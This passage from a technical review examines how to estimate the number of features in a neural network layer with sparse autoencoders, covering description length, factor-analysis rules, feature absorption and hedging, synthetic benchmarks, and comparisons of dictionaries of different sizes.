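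*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that the form of the code has a similar effect in DINOv3, a vision model. It compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose entries are small blocks of several dimensions. At the tolerance it examined, the block dictionaries needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest. Switching to blocks changes what one dictionary entry means, so it also changes the feature count.

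A dictionary that is too small has a related problem. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) analysed concepts that are either on or off and have perpendicular directions of length one. If every latent stands for a single concept, the average squared error and L0 add up to the average number of concepts present, so leaving out a concept that appears on 3% of inputs lowers L0 by 0.03 and raises the error by 0.03. A latent that merges two concepts can lower the total, because one active latent reconstructs both concepts when they appear together.

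When the best SAE at a given L0 merges concepts, any SAE with one concept per latent must therefore have either a higher error or a higher L0. Mencattini and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions can't all be perpendicular. They measure simplicity by L0 and leave the decoder out of the measure. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* instead uses the average sum of the latents' values, and it also leaves out the dictionary. Under either measure, an SAE can have a low score even if its latents combine several features.

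### Older rules for choosing a number

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before SAEs. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measured variables by a smaller number of hidden factors. The analyst computes the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one component, with each measured variable scaled to have variance 1. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

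John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to allow for chance. The analyst generates many random data sets of the same shape, or shuffles each column of the real data separately, and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps each component whose eigenvalue exceeds, for example, the 95th percentile of the corresponding random eigenvalues, and stops at the first component that doesn't.

The two rules give different results in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). In language models' scores on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the Kaiser rule would keep a second factor. Parallel analysis rejected that factor because the 95th percentile for shuffled data was 1.92.

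Other recent work applies parallel analysis to language models in much the same way, to scores or behaviour:

- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) retained five factors in benchmark scores.
- *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) studied 19 behavioural traits across 73 to 89 variants of each model. The rule supported three factors for two Qwen models and four for a Nemotron model. With only 14 to 18 fine-tuned variants per model, it supported one or two.
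- *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) chose parallel analysis over the Kaiser rule because the Kaiser rule tends to keep too many factors.

Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes a shadowing effect, in which very large signals hide smaller ones. Rules for choosing the number of factors often conflict. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package for analysing questionnaires through text embeddings, ran five rules on one data set. Two indicated five factors, two indicated six, and one indicated two. The package takes the most common answer and breaks ties by choosing the smaller number, which gives five.

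None of these analyses counts the features in a layer, and parallel analysis couldn't do so under superposition. A layer with n neurons has an n × n correlation matrix with only n eigenvalues, so parallel analysis can never return more than n factors, however many features the layer represents.

Description length in dictionary learning has no such ceiling. Ayonrinde and colleagues follow Ramírez and Sapiro, who in 2012 used it to select among sparse codes: the best dictionary is the one that captures the most regularity and so gives the shortest description of the data. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) builds a similar idea into training. In the notation used for SAEs above, with one column per input in H and Z, it minimises

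‖H − WZ‖² + λ Σᵢₜ |zᵢₜ| + Σᵢ maxₜ |zᵢₜ|

The three terms penalize the remaining error, the active values, and the dictionary entries. The last term counts only the largest value of each entry i over all inputs t. It is therefore zero for an entry that never fires, and otherwise penalizes the entry mainly for being used at all rather than for each use.

An earlier paper on the same approach, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), tested it on CIFAR-100 images. The method reconstructed images better than an ordinary sparsity penalty at high sparsity, and concentrated its use on fewer dictionary entries. The 2026 paper uses the method to compress the visual representations inside vision-language models. The number of entries that survive still depends on the relative weights of the three terms.

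Bayesian methods can use a prior over the number of features instead of a penalty. The Indian buffet process, which Ghahramani and Griffiths introduced in 2005, is a probability distribution over tables with one row per input and an unlimited number of columns. Each column is a potential feature, and a 1 marks an input that has it. *An Infinite BART model* (2025) gives the general rule for adding rows. A new input can share features with earlier inputs, with common features more likely, and it also has a random number of new features.

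In the simplest version, row t adds γ/t new columns on average, where γ is also the average number of 1s per row. The expected total after N rows is about γ (ln N + 0.58), or about 1,400 features with γ = 65 and a billion tokens. The general rule has another parameter, η, which slows the decline in new columns per row. Setting it to 0.5 raises the expected total to about 4.6 million, still with 65 active per token. The data can move the final estimate away from either figure, but an analyst using this prior still has to choose how fast new features should appear.

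### Simplicity as evidence

People disagree about what we can learn from a simple dictionary, and this disagreement underlies the choice of a rule. Realists hold that a model has a definite set of features and that simplicity helps us find it. Pragmatists hold that features are a convenient description, and that a simpler description is easier to use but no more likely to be true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi lean towards realism. They argue that good explanations have "truth-conducive" virtues, meaning that an explanation with more of them is more likely to be true, other things equal. Two of the virtues they consider most important are simplicity and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change would make it less accurate, or more complex without enough gain in accuracy. They criticise the habit of enlarging dictionaries, or allowing more active latents, without a clear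 justification, since an analyst who can always add latents can accommodate almost any result.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit description length with solving three problems for SAEs: it avoids undesirable feature splitting, gives a principled choice of width, and makes the explanation unique. The examples above suggest that this is too generous, because the selected width changes with the tolerance, the amount of data and the code, and correlated features still produce composed latents. They accept that the right measure of simplicity is an open question, one that also arises in work that decomposes a network's weights. They also think it is still unclear how to ensure that SAEs pick out features that affect the model's behaviour.

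In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey state that they do not guarantee that an SAE's latents are the "true" factors that generated the activations. In the forum version, they say that simpler explanations are preferable but decline to define features as the simplest decomposition.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more direct argument from simplicity to truth. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of feature directions, with at most k of the F features active on any input. It also assumes that no combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling out, and that the inputs mix every set of k features in sufficiently varied proportions. The paper proves that any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly must then be less efficient, provided that its directions meet the same condition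 on cancellation for its own maximum number of active latents. No such dictionary can have a smaller maximum number of active latents, and any with fewer than F entries must use at least 2k of them on some input.

They explain the result with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", which replaces two words with one and shortens most descriptions. But to describe a tree standing alone, this person would need a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary would then be as large as one with "sidewalk" and "tree", and the description of the lone tree would be longer.

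This theorem assumes that features mix in varied proportions, but A and B are on-or-off features that only ever appear together in one proportion. The two-feature example is therefore not a counterexample, even though its three composed latents need only one active at a time and its two simple latents sometimes need both. If A and B could appear together in many proportions, a single direction for "both" would no longer reproduce every mixture. The theorem therefore supports the realist only where its conditions hold, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge that it doesn't prove that a real model has such features. Their result for dictionaries smaller than F also assumes that the analyst has chosen a suitable k.

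Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, doubts that such a set exists for a whole model. He thinks there is good evidence for the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, but that the strong hypothesis, that they represent all or nearly all of them this way, is probably false. He also questions whether the world divides naturally into simple concepts, since "dog" could be one concept or a compound of many breeds.

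When a model can recall facts for which a dictionary has no latent, researchers sometimes infer that the dictionary is missing many features. Smith replies that this follows only if the model needs a separate direction for everything it knows. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he argues that a system can know something "tacitly", in how it behaves, without storing it as a separate item. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose a move because it scored best in a deep search. The reasons for the move may not be represented anywhere in the system, in which case a larger dictionary wouldn't reveal a direction for them.

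One reader of the essay objected that current methods may be unable to tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't interpret. Smith agreed that linearity and interpretability are separate questions and that experiments on linearity alone are hard to design. Another reader compared features to quasiparticles in physics, such as the holes in a semiconductor. Holes are missing electrons that engineers treat as particles because this makes the material's behaviour easier to describe. By this analogy, a count of features could be useful and correct within a given description without being the only possible count.

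The pragmatic position is easier to defend than realism if description length is the only evidence. Any set of activations has a shortest description within a given family of codes, whether or not the network that produced it has discrete features, so finding that description doesn't show that such features exist. Testing realism requires predictions that could fail. Smith suggested one in the discussion below the essay. If a true set of features exists, a wide or well-tuned enough SAE should converge on it, perhaps with a visible change as the analyst varies the settings. In 2024 he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg derive a related prediction, that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data.

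## Experiments with a known number of features

The simplest way to check whether an SAE can find a true set of features is to build data from known features. An experimenter picks F directions, makes each artificial activation by adding a few of them together, trains SAEs of several sizes on these activations, and compares their latents with the original directions. The first results were encouraging and led to an early attempt to count the features in a language model.

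### 512 features in 256 dimensions

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features. An average of five features were active at a time, and some were active more often than others. They scored each learned dictionary by finding each true direction's largest overlap with any latent, then averaging over all 512. A score of 1 means every direction has an exact match.

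With a suitable penalty, a dictionary of 512 latents recovered almost all the features, but so did dictionaries up to eight times as large. Latents that match no feature don't affect the score, so a high score shows only that the dictionary is large enough.

Nobody can compute this score for a real model, so the team looked for ways to estimate F without knowing the true directions. One was to look for dead latents. On the artificial data, there were almost none until D exceeded 512, unless the penalty was too high. An analyst could therefore estimate F by enlarging the dictionary until dead latents appeared.

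They also used agreement between dictionaries as a signal, comparing each dictionary with every larger one. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features must agree, but there are many different ways to be wrong. If the smaller dictionary has too few latents, some may be mixtures of features that the larger one separates. If both have too many, their surplus latents probably won't match. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has exactly F latents.

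The argument has a gap, because a small dictionary might find only the most common features, which would all reappear in the larger dictionaries. A reader suggested this in a commentary, *explaining taking features out of superposition with sparse*, after noticing that agreement in the published plot seemed to peak at half the true number of features.

Neither signal gave a usable count for a language model with 31 million parameters. Sharkey and colleagues studied a layer of 1,024 neurons and tried dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents. None had dead latents, and agreement never rose above about 0.4. Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implied more than 100,000 features, or about 100 per neuron. (The published ratio of 400 per dimension divides by 256, the width of the model's main pathway, rather than the width of the layer the SAEs read.) The team called the evidence very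 weak, and Sharkey later regretted giving a figure because many people read too much into it.

He also regretted dividing the sparsity penalty by D. At the same setting, the penalty per unit of activity was only a hundredth as large in a dictionary of 102,400 latents as in one of 1,024. This probably made latents in the largest dictionaries less likely to die, which weakens the main evidence for the figure of 100,000.

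The team repeated the work on a much smaller model, with 64 neurons in the layer, and on artificial data with eight features per dimension. In Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, the plots for the model and the artificial data look much more alike than before. The accompanying post, *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, attributes the earlier mismatch to training the SAEs for too short a time. It "very, very tentatively" puts the layer's count at 512 to 1,024 features and estimates that about 600 were easy to label. Of a sample of 31 latents described in the slides, six are labelled "polysemantic" (responding to unrelated things), some with a question mark, and one may be dead.

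The artificial data of 2022 was also unusually easy. Some features were more common than others, but each fired independently of the rest. In text, features can depend on each other. For example, the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". Several later experiments added such dependence, and the SAEs made errors that could not have occurred on the 2022 data.

### Too many latents

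*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) constructs a case where the training objective favours too many latents. Each 100-dimensional activation is either μ or −μ, chosen by a coin flip, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every dimension. Both points are at distance 2 from the origin, so the two groups can be distinguished more than 95% of the time.

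Two latents, pointing towards μ and −μ, are enough to describe the coin flip. An SAE with only two latents finds this solution when λ is between about 1 and 3. Makelov and colleagues compared the best dictionary of this type with an untrained one of 1,000 latents. They drew its encoder directions at random from a scaled-down copy of the data distribution, used the same directions in the decoder, and gave every latent the same bias. After they tuned the scale for each λ, the random dictionary reached a lower total loss across the whole range they compared, which ended at λ ≈ 7, where the best two-latent dictionary fired on fewer than 2% of inputs.

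More data would not change this result, because the random dictionary was never fitted to a sample. When Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with many latents on the same distribution, the SAEs also ended up with many active latents at every λ.

The objective probably favours surplus latents here because most of the variance is noise, which contributes 100 units while the coin flip contributes 4. Two latents along μ can account for at most 5 of these 104 units, the 4 from the flip and the 1 unit of noise in the same direction. Additional latents can account for some of the other 95%, and explaining a unit of noise variance lowers the squared error as much as explaining a unit of feature variance. The example proves that the objective can favour surplus latents, but few layers are likely to be this noisy relative to their features, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

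Surplus latents can also leave the objective unchanged. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes an idealised form of feature splitting in which narrow latents share a broad latent's direction and divide its inputs between them. Whenever the broad latent would have fired, exactly one narrow latent fires with the same value. The reconstruction, the L0 and the sum of the latents' values are therefore the same for one latent as for fifty, so a standard objective does not favour the smaller number.

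Composed latents, discussed in the previous section, also add to the count. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports finding composed latents in place of the true features at every learning rate and penalty tested.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies of features. If so, an SAE splitting a broad latent is no evidence that the network lacks the broad feature.

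### The right number, divided wrongly

A dictionary can have exactly F latents and still misrepresent the features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, each latent matched one feature. When a feature present on 5% of inputs instead appeared only alongside one present on 25%, the latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the latent for the rarer feature pointed along a mixture of the two directions.

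This is feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty causes it. Take a general feature with direction g and a specific feature with direction s, perpendicular and of length one. Both are present on a fraction p₁₁ = 0.05 of inputs, the general feature is present alone on p₁₀ = 0.15, and the specific feature never occurs alone. Each has the value 1 when present. Now let the specific latent's direction be s + δg, and let the general latent fire at only 1 − δ when both features are present. On those inputs the reconstruction is

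(s + δg) + (1 − δ)g = s + g

which is correct for every δ between 0 and 1. The average sum of the latents' values, which the penalty multiplies by λ, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With δ = 0, each latent represents one feature and the sum is 0.25. With δ = 1, the general latent doesn't fire at all when the specific feature is present, and the sum falls to 0.20. The reconstruction is the same in both cases, so the lower sum moves training towards full absorption. The general latent then misses a quarter of the inputs that have the general feature.

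The formula lets the length of the specific latent's direction exceed one. If the SAE fixes the length of its directions, as most do, the specific latent has to fire more strongly to compensate, and the sum at δ = 1 is about 0.22. This is still less than 0.25, so fixing the lengths weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, when they prompted it to name the first letter of a word. In one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which is specific to that word, fires instead. Its direction overlaps only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe finds, about a fifth of latent 6510's overlap. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar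 amount of the S direction.

They then tested whether the model uses that contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the spelling of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. After they took the S direction out of latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This test matters because a dictionary with absorption describes the activations just as accurately as one without it. The result gives a reason, beyond the experimenters' own idea of what the features should be, to think the model represents "starts with S" on this word too.

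*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every SAE it examined, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low because they include only cases in which one absorbing latent has by far the largest effect and the general latents don't fire at all.

### Too few latents

An SAE with too few latents can mix correlated features in one latent, rather than representing some features correctly and omitting the rest. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they tested an SAE with one latent on two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one. When the second feature appeared only with the first, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. When the features tended not to appear together, the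 latent contained a negative amount of the second.

This happens because mixing the features lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose that the first feature is present alone on 30% of inputs and both are present on another 10%. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second completely, so its average squared error is 0.100. Adding 0.3 parts of the second feature to one part of the first lowers the error to about 0.070, because the reconstruction becomes slightly worse on the 30% and much better on the 10%. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, since the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one.

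So a small dictionary doesn't simply contain a subset of a large one's features. The proposed explanation for the early agreement results, that small dictionaries find the common features intact, may be right for data in which features fire independently, but it is much less likely to hold for text.

Hedging also suggests a test of whether a dictionary is too small. If an SAE already has a latent for every feature, adding latents should remove nothing from the existing ones. If its latents are mixtures of features, adding a latent should remove part of the mixture from them. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. They also trained a copy without new latents on the same text to exclude changes due to the extra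 training alone.

The resulting measure was highest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and declined as D increased, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. This could mean the layer has more than 65,536 features, or that surplus latents in a real model keep rearranging the others at any dictionary size. The artificial examples don't establish that the measure would reach zero at F in a real model.

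An SAE can also miss features when it has more than enough latents to represent them. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 predicts a name in sentences such as one where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to Mary. One part of the model receives information about both the repeated name (John) and the other name (Mary). The data contained 216 names, and a dictionary built from labels needed about 500 directions. SAEs with up to 8,192 latents often learned as many latents for the non-repeated names as there were names, but never more than 22 for the repeated names.

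The only obvious difference was that the directions for the repeated names were somewhat shorter. When the researchers gradually reduced the contribution of the other names, the SAEs found fewer latents for those names and more for the repeated ones. Artificial data in which the two groups of features differed only in magnitude produced a similar imbalance, but it disappeared under a looser standard for matching latents to features. A count based on latents may therefore depend on how strongly a model writes each feature, and that strength is a poor guide to whether the model uses the feature.

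### The wrong number active

An analyst also has to choose k, and a wrong choice can make latents mix features even when the dictionary is the right size. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built data with an average of 11 active features and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent included parts of features that tended to occur with its own. In a smaller example with a true average of 2, an L0 of 1.8 was low enough to cause mixing.

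Setting L0 too low therefore appears to be the worse mistake, and an analyst who prefers the sparser of two dictionaries is more likely to make it. An analyst also cannot choose k first and D afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues had already found that the best penalty depended on the dictionary size, partly because they divided the penalty by D.

### A different objective and a harder generator

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing D alone reduces one error but increases the other. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which change the objective instead. The latents have a fixed order. The first group has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. If an early latent for "starts with S" left out "short",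 the early reconstruction would be worse, because it can't use the later latent for "short".

Shi and colleagues report that on Gemma-2-2B this reduced the rate of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. *SAEBench* (2025), a comparison of more than 200 SAEs, found that going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every design except Matryoshka.

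However, the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, so they hedge more. According to *Feature Hedging*, changing the relative weights of the groups can improve the balance, but both errors remain. The method also doesn't estimate F, since the analyst must choose the size of each group as well as the total.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data with the hierarchy, correlation and unequal frequencies that text probably has. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the recommended SAE has 4,096 latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. When each latent was paired with a different true feature, the average overlap ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the SAEs.

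The usual scores for SAEs barely reflected these differences. Accuracy on a common probing test was above 0.99 across the whole range. On another test, which checks whether removing latents can remove a misleading correlation, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored better than a perfect dictionary containing the first 4,096 true features with their exact values.

Reconstruction error can mislead in the same way. SAEs that use matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, reconstructed the data well by exploiting interference between the true directions, without learning those directions. Choosing D equal to F doesn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues cite artificial data on which such dictionaries recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in one setting.

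Because the recommended dictionary is a quarter of the size of the true set, these experiments measure the quality of latents at a fixed D. They don't test whether an analyst who didn't know the true number of features would arrive at 16,384. The much simpler data from 2022 is still the closest to a test of counting methods.

### Board games

Models trained on transcripts of chess or Othello games are a middle case. Nobody chose their features, but the rules determine the state of the board after every move, and a model needs that information to predict legal moves. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, checked how much of the board state SAEs recover. One score, coverage, measures how well a single latent can identify each property of the board, such as a particular piece on a particular square. The other, board reconstruction, combines all the latents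 that were at least 95% precise for a property in the training games and tests them on new games.

| Method, chess | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a randomly initialised model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between the first two rows shows that the SAEs detect something the model learned. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 is probably because many board properties are split across several narrower latents, each of which reliably indicates the property but misses some cases. If so, there would be more latents than properties, even in the part of the model that researchers understand best.

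Dictionaries of 8,192 latents recovered the board better than dictionaries of 4,096, but scores that don't use the known board showed no clear difference between the two sizes. An analyst who didn't know the rules of chess would therefore have had no reason to prefer the larger size.

Some apparent successes had a simpler explanation. At an early layer where probes find little information about the board, the board reconstruction score was still 0.52. It dropped to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, which one can guess without following the game. The list of properties may also include things the model hardly encodes. Probes did poorly on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, so an SAE's failure to find these is weak evidence of a flaw in the SAE.

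### From the generator to the model

A failure on artificial data is usually more informative than a success, because the generators described here satisfy the linear representation hypothesis exactly or almost exactly. If a method can't recover the features under these conditions, there is little reason to trust its count for a language model. Success is only a minimum requirement, which is how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark. When the early estimate failed to carry over, Sharkey and colleagues listed several ways a real layer might differ from their data, including background noise and features that correspond to a spread of directions instead of one.

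Even the known number of features depends on a convention. In the two-Gaussian example, the generator makes one binary choice along one line. The ideal dictionary has two latents only because a latent's value can't be negative. If it could be, one latent would be enough.

Training a network on data from F known features doesn't establish how many features the network represents, because it may ignore some of them or compute new ones from combinations. The chess model's low coverage, for example, could mean that the SAEs split features that the model represents whole. Or the model itself might represent the board in narrower units, such as a knight on a certain square in a certain kind of position. A linear probe could still score 0.98 by adding these units together, so neither the probe nor the coverage score can determine which units the model uses.

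## Dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, but researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer and compare those. If the layer has a fixed set of F features, then once an SAE has room for all of them, extra latents should capture no new features, the reconstruction error should stop falling, or the extra latents should never fire. None of the series of dictionaries described below shows any of these changes.

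### From 512 latents to 16 million

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount an early example of feature splitting from Bricken and colleagues. One latent in a small dictionary fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. A larger dictionary for the same layer had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary (ASCII) characters. Similarly, small dictionaries had latents for mathematical text in general, and larger ones had latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

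Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a different effect in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet: a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent at all. They also looked at cities, animals and foods. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that how often such a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. A rare concept may therefore be missing from a dictionary even if the model represents it, and a larger dictionary will tend to include rarer concepts.

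In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier, which has 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. So even with 16 million latents, the dictionary omitted or distorted a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

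More recent public collections have used much smaller dictionaries. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* lists dictionary sizes of about 16,000 to 256,000 latents for Gemma Scope 2 and 32,000 to 80,000 for Qwen-Scope. The paper's own SAEs, for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The "millions" in its title are presumably a total over many dictionaries. Qwen3-1.7B alone has 28 layers with three sites each, and 65,000 latents at each site add up to about 5.5 million.

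The paper evaluates its dictionaries by the variance they explain and by how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions. Neither measure estimates F. The larger dictionaries were not always better. On the outputs of attention layers, dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently than those of 16,000 at the same L0. The paper suggests that splitting and absorption may be the cause, but it doesn't test this.

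### Two readings of a split

One reading of the base64 example is that the three narrow latents are the true features, and that the small dictionary covered them with one latent because it didn't have room for all three. This fits the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that ever larger SAEs approach some idealised set of features. If the conjecture is right, small dictionaries undercount the features.

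Alternatively, the model may represent "base64" and "digit" separately, and the SAE may have combined them because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. The broad latent would then match the model better, the narrow ones would be artefacts of the penalty, and large dictionaries would overcount features.

Researchers can't choose between these readings just by noting that the narrow latents have similar directions, because both predict it. A model might store related features close together, or the narrow latents might all contain the same base64 direction. The meanings of the latents are a little more informative. "Letter in base64" and "digit in base64" look like combinations of base64 with a property of the current character. But no single character shows whether a base64 string encodes ASCII text, so the third latent is harder to dismiss as a combination of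 this kind. (Splitting can also occur when several latents cover different parts of a feature manifold, and then neither the broad latent nor the narrow ones are the right unit.)

Each reading could also be correct for a different part of the same dictionary. An SAE might use several latents for common combinations and still have none for a rare chemical element. Its latent count would then be too high for the combinations and too low for the elements, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

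### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units of analysis. A canonical set of units must be unique (no other set is equally good), complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A dictionary's size is a correct count of features only if the dictionary meets all three conditions. If the set isn't unique, for instance, there may be several equally good counts.

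Eight SAEs were trained on layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2 model, each with 300 million tokens of text and the same sparsity penalty.

| Dictionary size (D) | L0 | Mean squared error | Reduction from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
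| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

Later doublings of the dictionary size reduce the error less than the first few did, but the error is still falling at the largest size, and there is no sharp break that would suggest a value for F.

To find out what the additional latents do, the team developed a method called SAE stitching. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one, without retraining either, and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the smaller SAE lacked the latent's information, and rise if it already had it, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice. For example, if an activation contains one unit of some direction and both SAEs reconstruct it perfectly, the combined reconstruction contains two units, which is as far from the correct value as leaving the direction out.

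Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions instead. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the largest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. (For directions of length one, cosine similarity is the same as the overlap defined earlier.) They called a latent "novel" if this maximum was below 0.7 and a "reconstruction latent" if it was above. Adding novel latents tended to reduce the error, while adding reconstruction latents tended to increase it.

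Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the 768-latent SAE. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and the latents nearest to it in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent fires than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

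The remaining 879 are reconstruction latents. They have only 768 latents to match, so at least 111 must share their closest match with another latent, as expected if some latents had split.

A smaller SAE already has its own versions of these latents, so the researchers replaced those versions with the larger SAE's instead of adding to them. They linked every pair of latents with a similarity above 0.7 and swapped each connected group from the smaller SAE for its counterparts from the larger one. The swaps almost always lowered L0. The researchers converted the SAE with 768 latents into the one with 1,536 by adding the novel latents first and then making the swaps, and they continued in the same way up to 12,288.

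In some of the connected groups, one latent in the larger dictionary was similar to several in the smaller one. A latent that combines two from the smaller dictionary would produce this pattern, but ordinary splitting wouldn't.

The result is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a similarity above 0.7, so only about 6% counted as novel. When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 43% did. Random differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

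However, the figure of 657 depends on the similarity threshold the analyst chooses, so it is not a count of the features that the smaller SAE lacks. Similarity varies continuously, with many latents close to 1 and a long tail of lower values. For two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the team found that 0.4 was a better threshold than 0.7, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 counts as a reconstruction latent there but as novel in the other model. At 0.4, a latent can count as a reconstruction of an older one even though the older direction accounts for only 16% of its squared length.

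The threshold can also misclassify composed latents. Suppose a new latent is the sum of m perpendicular directions of equal length, each already belonging to a latent in the smaller dictionary. Its similarity to each of them is 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.58 for three. A sum of two is just similar enough to count as a reconstruction latent, while a sum of three counts as novel even though the smaller dictionary already has all its parts. Measuring the change in error could reveal this duplication.

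The change in error is also an imperfect measure. Adding latents raises L0, the number of latents active per token, which usually allows a more accurate reconstruction anyway. Some of the 10% improvement may therefore come from using more latents per token rather than from information that the smaller SAE had missed.

### Taking latents apart

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE that decomposes another SAE's latents. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of the second-largest GPT-2 SAE, rather than on activations, and it learned to rebuild each direction from a few "meta-latents". It had 2,304 meta-latents, and an average of four were active for each direction, so each meta-latent was active for an average of about 85 directions.

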